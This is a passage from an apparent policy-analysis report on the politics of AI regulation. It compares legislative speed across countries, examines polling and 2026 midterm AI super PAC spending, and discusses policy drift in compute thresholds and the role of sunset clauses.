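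Burnham's own view seems to have changed at the end of that month. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI was "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. Then a cyberattack, which he said AI tools had enabled, disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute warned him that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. On 30 November he told senior MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

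He still didn't promise a frontier AI bill. The only bill in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is a cybersecurity bill that would cover data centres and make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It wouldn't regulate how developers build or test models. Leicht predicted this response to an AI-assisted attack.

Britain could nevertheless change faster than any other democracy discussed here. If Burnham decides he wants a frontier AI law, nobody else in the British system can do much more than delay it.

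### China's quick measures and missing law

China's Communist Party leadership has no opposition party or independent legislature to persuade, so a simple count of veto players would predict fast rules of every kind. The country's ministries have moved fast. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final version with six other bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep illegal content out of its output and use lawful training data. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

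Seven Chinese government bodies had to sign the text, but they still decided quickly, probably because they wanted much the same thing. They didn't agree on everything, though. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version asks companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that they don't offer to the public. Companies had complained that the draft was unworkable, and parts of the government wanted the industry to grow.

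China's rules on labelling AI-generated content came into force in September 2025, about a year after the first draft. China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but no such law has followed.

A ministry can write measures under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. A general law would have to settle which ministry is in charge and how much risk to accept for the sake of growth, and Chinese officials are likely to disagree on both questions. As long as the measures work well enough, the leadership has little reason to force a decision. American presidents also turn to executive action when they cannot get a statute, but China's leaders could presumably get one if they wanted it badly.

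### Lighter duties in South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The opposition-controlled parliament impeached him eleven days later, and on 26 December it approved the AI law by 260 votes to 1.

The parties could agree because the law required little that any of them disliked. It combined 19 bills and paired support for the AI industry with modest duties. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring. Developers of very large models must also assess and reduce risks, and the government set the compute threshold for this at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year.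 An earlier set of bills, which began in 2020, had expired with the previous parliament in May 2024, so counting only the seven months makes South Korea look faster than it was.

Japan's law is lighter still. The cabinet approved the bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May with opposition votes, which the government needed in the lower house. The law sets up an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law contains no fines.

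Both votes fit the idea that small steps pass easily. But neither government tried to pass something like the EU's AI Act, so the votes are poor evidence that either country could have done so as quickly.

### How the calendar ended Canada's bill

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The act would have placed duties on "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. It was part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law, so legislators had to settle both subjects together.

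Justin Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority in the House of Commons and depended on the New Democrats for most of this period. Critics called the bill's AI section vague and said the government had consulted too few people. In late 2023 the minister proposed long amendments, partly to cover general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, ending the session. In Canada, as in Britain, unfinished government bills die when a session ends unless legislators agree to revive them or carry them over.

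Prorogation explains when the bill died better than why. A bill with strong support would probably have left committee within two and a half years. Mark Carney's government, which won the election that April, could have revived the bill but chose to emphasise AI adoption instead. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that Canada had focused too much on warnings and regulation.

### Summit declarations

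International agreements are the extreme case of veto politics, because no state has to accept a text it dislikes. At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. The United States and China were both among them. So many governments could sign because the declaration placed no binding duties on them.

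At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the more specific promises came from companies. CSIS counts 20 that signed voluntary safety commitments, which it ranks among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. The later summits moved away from safety. France called its 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, but unlike veto players in a legislature, they couldn't stop about 60 other countries from signing it. At the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and didn't address national security enough. A host therefore has to balance the strength of a text against the number of signatures, and a compromise may lose both states that want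 a stronger text and states that want a weaker one.

Burnham will face that choice as host of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 under which people keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check the developers' work. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, therefore also has the position closest to the status quo. If Burnham insists on an American signature, Trump will largely decide what the compact contains.

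### Numbers, agendas and the fear of losing investment

The number of veto players seems to matter mainly after a government has decided it wants a demanding law. It helps explain why the EU needed three years and why Canada's minority government made such slow progress. It does little to predict when a government will decide to act, and it hardly matters for light duties like Japan's.

Control of the agenda explains more of the differences between these countries than the number of veto players does. British ministers could leave a popular proposal off the timetable for years, and a Canadian prime minister could end a session with his own bill unfinished. The US Congress has far more veto players than the British Parliament, but no single leader controls the agendas of the fifty state legislatures. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws while the British government,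 despite its large majority, was still deciding whether to publish a draft bill.

Fear of losing investment is the hardest of these influences to measure, because ministers seldom publicly admit to it. It probably explains much of Britain's delay in early 2025, and it may have led China to soften its draft and Japan to leave fines out of its law. But California had more AI companies to lose than any country outside the United States and still passed a law. This may be because those companies were already there and would have found it expensive to leave, whereas Britain was still trying to attract them.

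## How far do public concern and political spending move lawmakers?

Companies can discourage politicians from regulating them, but this is harder when voters are paying attention. Most Americans already wanted stricter AI rules before 2026. During that year, more of them began to treat AI as a reason to vote for or against a candidate, but much of their anger was about data centres, the buildings full of chips that AI runs on, and there was less attention to how frontier developers test their models. Technology investors and AI safety supporters spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections, and so far there is little sign that the money changed any law.

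### Why business does better when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper, the political scientist who later ran the experiments on bank scandals, set out a theory of business influence in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules help decide who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters follow them, and Culpepper found that managers of big firms usually got the rules they wanted. Managers had more trouble over executive pay, which voters notice.

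Mastering takeover law wins a politician almost no votes, so most politicians leave the subject to officials and working groups, where companies supply much of the expertise. Journalists also rely on companies to explain it. Once voters care, a politician who sides with business can lose their seat to a rival who opposes it. Companies still have their lobbyists and experts, but they have less influence.

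Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will do best on details that few people follow, such as definitions, revenue tests and who may read the blacked-out parts of a safety plan. The late weakening of California's S.B. 53 fits this prediction. The theory also predicts that companies will start to lose on any AI issue that voters notice. Because voters' attention affects each issue separately, public anger about a local data centre may not weaken a developer's influence over audit rules.

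AI fits the theory less well in one respect, because the managers Culpepper studied mostly wanted the same thing, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have financed opposing election campaigns. When companies disagree, we can't predict from low salience which of them will win.

### Many people want regulation, but few vote on it

Support for AI regulation is high and has been rising. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the share who want more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Millman (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey that also found distrust of big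 technology companies across party lines.

Concern about AI is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Most adults in a September survey think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026). A CNBC survey, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, asked registered voters whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules.

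These questions measure support, but to measure salience, pollsters have to ask about AI alongside other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, and AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy. An October NBC News poll, discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country.

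| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% support |
| AP-NORC, September | Whether the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | About 80% yes |
| CNBC, autumn | A pause in advanced AI until Congress passes rules | 52% for a pause, 32% against |
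| Pew Research Center, October | Whether AI is "very important" to the voter's choice | 44% yes, compared with 84% for the economy |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |

The wording of the questions explains some of the differences. Few people tell pollsters they oppose safety standards or human control, because neither question mentions a downside. A pause has an obvious downside, and a much smaller majority supported it. The pollsters also interviewed different groups, so a gap of a few points between two polls means little.

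A policy can have high public support and still be politically weak. In a group of 100 voters that matched the Navigator poll, 66 would want more regulation and 12 would want less. If two of the 66 and four of the 12 would change their vote over AI, a politician who sided with the majority would lose two votes on balance. The numbers of vote-changers are invented, but politicians have to guess at them, and a poll that measures only support doesn't help them do that.

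The politicians who matter most for federal law are the few Republican senators whose votes a stricter bill would need. Most Republicans want more regulation, but relatively few would judge a senator by it. In Pew's poll, 34% of voters who backed Republican candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of those who backed Democrats. In the veto player model, the surge in concern has been weakest among the voters whose concern would do most to change the outcome.

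### What voters meant by "AI and data centers"

On election day, 3 November, AI suddenly looked far more important to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues cited the result as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI policy. The sample was adequate, since NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes what is apparently the same survey, which the firm SSRS conducted among tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, with a margin of error of 0.6 points.

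The 56% and the 3% in NBC's October poll can both be right because one question let voters rate many issues as important and the other made them choose among issues. Asked about issues one at a time, about nine in ten voters also cited corruption and the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When they could pick only one, the economy came first and democracy second. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found that the cost of living motivated them most, and that health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also played a part.

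The exit poll also combined at least two subjects. Lau and colleagues describe the question as about "AI and data centers", Reason refers to "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Whichever wording voters saw, a person angry about electricity bills would give the same answer as one afraid of losing a job or one afraid of rogue models. The person angry about bills might be satisfied with a ban on new data centres, which would not change the rules on model testing. The poll also doesn't distinguish a voter who switched from a Democrat who dislikes data centres but would have voted for the party anyway.

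In a separate exit poll question, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is a clear sign of worry, but it doesn't show how many people based their vote on it.

The evidence is better for data centres alone, because voters could decide on them directly. About 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters approved nearly all of these measures, though trackers disagree about the exact results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building a data centre in their own community.

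Politicians had noticed public concern before the vote. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Culpepper's theory predicts this kind of reversal once an issue becomes salient. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who promised a full moratorium on construction.

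Even so, campaigning on data centres may not have won many seats. Reason notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to distinguish themselves. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to use the issue. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that AI decided the election.

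Leicht argues that such measures miss much of the concern about AI, because people who worry about it may tell pollsters they care about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies. This is probably true of some voters, since the main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity prices, which pollsters would count as concern about the cost of living. But the argument is hard to test, because if worry about jobs can always count as worry about AI, no poll could show that AI's salience is low.

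### An experiment on state legislators

Voters' concern is only one influence on lawmakers, who also hear from campaigners and experts. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, tested which kind of message gets a legislator's attention. With The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators, randomly assigning each to receive a story about AI, expert information, or a plainer control message.

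The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone in their office clicked links to further material, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI policy. Stories and expert information both attracted more engagement than the control message. Stories did about as well as expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject.

Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence about what gets attention, and the data came from real legislative offices before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. In Culpepper's theory, companies' superior knowledge should help them most in such periods. The experiment suggests that a campaigner with a good story can at least get a hearing. But clicking takes almost no effort, and in many offices a staff member probably did it. A legislator who attends a webinar because of a moving story may still rely on a company's engineers to define a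 "frontier model".

### The money on each side

Campaigners with a good story also face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of differing state laws, launched a network of super PACs in August 2025. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the network was modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which amassed a huge fund to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties.

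*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Leading the Future's committees include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A linked nonprofit can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

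Public First, which formed some months later to oppose it, campaigns for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. News reports still often describe Public First's election committees as Anthropic-backed. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports.

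| | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional primaries, filings to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Congressional general elections, filings to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by Public First alone |
| Winners among the candidates backed | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17, for Public First alone |

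The post-election totals are larger partly because they cover the last two weeks, and probably also because they include other kinds of spending, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Both networks were among the biggest single-issue groups of the year, though Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and attributes the caution to public hostility. Culpepper's theory would predict such a retreat. But the groups on the popular side also concentrated on primaries, putting about 82% of their congressional spending there, compared with about 76% for Leading the Future, by CNBC's figures. The simpler explanation is that advertising does more in a primary, where voters can't choose by party and may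 not know the candidates. Leading the Future gave roughly this reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### What the results say about the money's power

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85% overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. In the general election, it spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost a heavily Republican state despite more than $4.1 million in support. The network's Republican arm also backed losing House candidates in Montana and North Carolina.

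Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. However, several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. The results on both sides seem to reflect an election in which Republicans lost almost everywhere, and a candidate's position on AI seems to have made little difference.

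In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $310,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz, while a super PAC for stricter AI rules spent nearly $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and another $740,000 against one of his primary rivals. A casual observer might have expected each side to support the other party. Moskowitz kept the seat.

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district attracted the most attention. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Think Big spent $8.3 million to stop him, and a committee allied with Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%.

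Bores's loss doesn't show whether the spending worked, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received if both groups had stayed away. Opponents of regulation could conclude that attacking the author of an AI law works, while others could conclude that money doesn't work, since Bores lost with nearly twice as much outside money on his side. Endorsements, turnout or another candidate's choice to run could account for a four-point difference, and Leicht had written months earlier that Bores would probably lose simply because the field was crowded. Leicht also thought that the attacks gave Bores free publicity, so they might even have helped him on balance.

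Two other candidates who had worked on state AI laws did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Three candidates are too few to support a general rule, especially since they ran in different states against different opponents.

A threat can influence legislators even when the advertisements don't move voters, if the legislators believe it. The governor of Illinois signed his state's audit law in July, after Bores had lost, so the defeat didn't frighten everyone. It also cost the winners future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. A company that campaigns in public also draws attention to the issue, which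 it should avoid according to Culpepper's theory.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their agreement afterwards. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect, publicly supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, the Republican who later co-sponsored the outline of the SAFE AI Act, but this is poor evidence that its support changed her mind. Groups tend to support people who already agree with them, so donations and positions would be linked even if no donation ever persuaded anyone.

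Political spending may matter more for blocking bills than for passing them. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A group that keeps 41 senators on its side can therefore lose most of its races and still stop a stricter law. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law to override state AI laws, which would need 60 votes too. Its money can more easily preserve the status quo, in which states keep legislating, than secure the national rules its donors want.

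### Capture or expertise?

Elections happen every two years, while companies talk to lawmakers all the time. When a legislator accepts wording that a company suggested, the company may have captured the process, or the legislator may have needed facts that only the company had.

There is evidence of regulatory capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have had disproportionate influence on US federal rules. It also cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour companies. The lobbying by European start-ups in 2023 and the late changes to S.B. 53 are consistent with capture.

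Lawmakers also have reason to draw on companies' expertise. Anthropic helped Wiener with S.B. 53, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own models. For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed industry leaders, members of Congress and their staff, and analysed 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023–24. They saw areas where the two sides were beginning to agree, and proposed that government and industry set standards together while a market of private firms carries out audits. Their design includes safeguards against capture, which suggests that they take the danger seriously, though Carvão is a former IBM executive.

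Tran and colleagues tested one version of the capture argument, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for advice about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

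This finding counts against the idea that companies win by flooding the public record. It also weakens the defense that they mainly supply expertise, since one would then expect their comments to contain more evidence than other people's. Both conclusions are tentative, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and it can give officials information in private meetings. The study also did not measure how regulators used the comments.

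Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule that matches a company's wishes doesn't prove capture, since the company may have been right. A better test is whether independent experts would have made the same change. Removing the audits from S.B. 53 fails that test, since Newsom's own experts had recommended outside evaluation. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois is hard to explain simply as capture, unless the company expected something worse from the next state or from Congress.

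Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Illinois's audits come fairly close to that, but developers will choose and pay their auditors, as Enron did, which could make the auditors less independent.

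## How are AI rules changed after they are adopted?

Legislators can amend or repeal an AI law, a regulator can adjust it if the law allows, and some laws expire on a set date. A law can also stop working because AI changes and nobody updates the text.

Veto players who could have blocked a rule can also block its repeal once it is adopted. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its opponents would normally need the support of the House, 60 senators and the president to repeal it. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, notes that the same obstacles protect programmes such as Social Security, the US public pension. But he thinks the American left overestimates how safe these programmes are, since opponents can weaken them without abolishing them.

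### Policy drift

Farrell was discussing the work of Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale. Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) disputed the common view that US social policy had hardly changed since the 1970s. Most programmes had survived, but they protected people less well as society changed around them.

Hacker called this policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's effects because nobody updates the rules to suit new circumstances. The US minimum wage drifted in the 1980s, when inflation reduced its value. Inspection policy drifts if an agency keeps the same number of inspectors while the number of workplaces grows. Drift can also expand a policy, as it did with US disability insurance.

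Drift suits opponents of a law who can't repeal it, because a single veto player can block an update. Voters are also less likely to notice drift than a repeal, because they would have to compare what happened with what an updated law would have done. Drift can also happen unintentionally, when legislators are busy with other things. According to Galvin and Hacker, it is most likely when the parties are polarised, many people can block a change, and the law lacks an automatic update such as a link to inflation.

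Officials can also change what a law does by using it for a new purpose, which Galvin and Hacker call conversion. The Commerce Department did something like this in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

### What three years can do to a compute threshold

California's S.B. 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and S.B. 53 would not cover an equally capable model trained then. After three years, the same ability would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. About four months later, a developer could match the original model without reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ either.

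Doubling is a cautious assumption. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests to rank 179 models on a single scale of ability, then estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach each level fell. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction every year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much extra computation alone improves a model, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models.

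Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. Developers often don't reveal how much computation they used, and models soon score so well on most tests that the tests can't measure long-term progress. The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives sixtyfold or sixteenfold, depending on how the data are averaged.

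| Yearly reduction in computation | Source | Operations needed after three years to match a 10²⁶ model | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, lower figure | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |
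| 60-fold | MIRI, higher figure | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

These rates may not apply equally to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer, the design that most language models now use. The switch saves much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. A small developer would therefore gain less from better methods than a large one, and the threshold would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. But the paper extrapolates this finding from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller than the training runs to which it applies the finding.

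Distillation, or training a model on a larger model's output, could weaken the threshold faster. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Because New York dropped its separate rule for distilled models, it now covers them only if they meet its compute threshold.

### Raise the threshold or lower it?

People who agree that a threshold is out of date can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. In November 2025 the technology trade group CCIA complained that the Digital Omnibus had failed to raise the EU's "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). Barnett (2026) argues in the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* that governments must lower thresholds once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less computation.

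A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated because developers are using more computation and using it more efficiently. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including some that are no longer among the most capable. As efficiency improves, it also misses smaller models that can do what only the largest once could.

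Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the few leading developers has to rise as they use more computation, while one meant to identify models above a certain level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle which way the threshold should move. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising it. But the first reason the article gives as an example is "algorithmic improvements", which suggests lowering it.

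If changing the number required a new law, this disagreement could keep it where it is, between the values the most extreme veto players prefer.

### Who has to agree to each kind of change

| Way of changing a rule | Who has to agree | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| New EU law | The Commission proposes it, and Parliament and the Council accept it | The old text stays |
| New US federal law | The House, the Senate (usually with 60 votes) and the president | The old text stays |
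| Delegated act on the EU threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold stays |
| US agency regulation | The agency, within limits set by Congress and the courts | The old regulation stays |
| Scheduled review | Nobody for the review itself, but usually the legislature for any change | The old text stays |
| Renewal of an expiring law | Every veto player | The law ends |
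| Repeal of a US executive order | The president | The order stays |

A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power the legislators have given it. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

The Commission is in a much stronger position when it adopts a delegated act than when it proposes a law. To object to a delegated act requires a majority of all members of Parliament, or at least 20 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy can block a new law with one more government, but they would need 17 more to block a delegated act.

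Even so, the Commission hasn't changed the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarizes an internal Commission note, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models as a systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Designation lets the AI Office reach dangerous models below the threshold.

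By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and tens of models looked likely to exceed it within months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10²⁵. No veto player had blocked an update, but a rule can also drift when the only body that can start an update, here the Commission, doesn't do so.

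US agencies can also update rules without a new law, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that this has become slow and legally risky. Agencies have to follow so many procedures that they increasingly rely on guidance documents instead of formal regulations, which makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. The Under Secretary planned in the FRONTIER Act could apparently raise thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't use regulation to respond to more efficient training.

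### What scheduled reviews can do

A review puts a rule on the agenda at a known time but doesn't oblige anyone to change it. California's S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature and governor would still have to agree to any change, so the review could help a policy entrepreneur but wouldn't remove anyone's veto.

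According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the EU's AI Act, as originally adopted, requires a yearly review of its banned practices and high-risk uses, and broader reviews in 2028, 2029 and 2031. The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act, within the eight areas the Act already covers, but adding a ban requires a new law.

The European Commission published its first yearly review under the EU AI Act, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. Officials consulted national governments and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents for it. Most governments that took part in the discussion on bans saw no need for new ones, partly because they had little experience with the existing ones. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered such systems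 but promised to monitor the issue.

The scheduled review found a possible gap, since no existing ban covered AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had analysed incidents only up to May 2025, months before the Grok scandal made the problem urgent. The scandal opened an unscheduled political window, and negotiators agreed to ban such tools 13 days before the review reported the gap.

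### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

Unlike a review, an expiry date, such as the sunset clause Romano proposed for financial laws, forces lawmakers to make a decision. For example, on the earlier scale of duties from 0 to 100, suppose the veto players at 20, 30 and 60 replace a status quo of 10 with a law at 28. Three years later, they decide what to do next.

| Position of the most reluctant player | If the law is permanent | If the law is about to expire |
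|---|---|---|
| Still at 20 | It stays at 28 | They can agree on anything from 10 to 30 |
| An election brings in someone at 12 | It stays at 28 | They can agree on anything from 10 to 14 |
| An incident moves the player from 20 to 40 | They can agree on 28 to 32 | They can agree on anything from 10 to 50 |

The newcomer at 12 can't loosen a permanent law, because the players at 30 and 60 refuse. If the law expires, however, the newcomer can let the duties fall back to 10 by refusing to renew it, so the others have to accept a much weaker renewal or lose the law. The same mechanism can help people who want stricter rules. After an incident, the player at 30 would accept little tightening of a permanent law at 28, but would accept a rule near 50 to avoid going back to 10. An expiry date therefore makes larger changes possible in both directions and gives more influence to whoever writes the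 renewal bill.

The US ban on assault weapons shows how an expiry date can help a law's opponents. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. The House voted to repeal it in 1996, but the Senate didn't take up the bill and President Clinton had promised a veto. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so its opponents no longer needed the Senate or the president to agree to a repeal.

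The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, and the same limit applied to its new federal duties. If Congress failed to renew the act, developers would no longer face federal audits but would presumably face state laws again. Companies that wanted a single national rulebook would have to ask for renewal, and supporters of state regulation could demand stricter duties in return. Their leverage would depend on how many states had strict laws ready to enforce.

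If Congress had enacted the draft in December 2026 and the three years had started then, a policy window would have opened in 2029. Both sides could have prepared for it, which favours groups that can afford to keep staff on the subject until then. The window would also have fallen in a new president's first year, so the people bargaining over renewal might have had little in common with those who made the original deal.

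Some time-limited powers are renewed by default. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension, so opponents have to win a vote to end it.

### How quickly executive measures disappear

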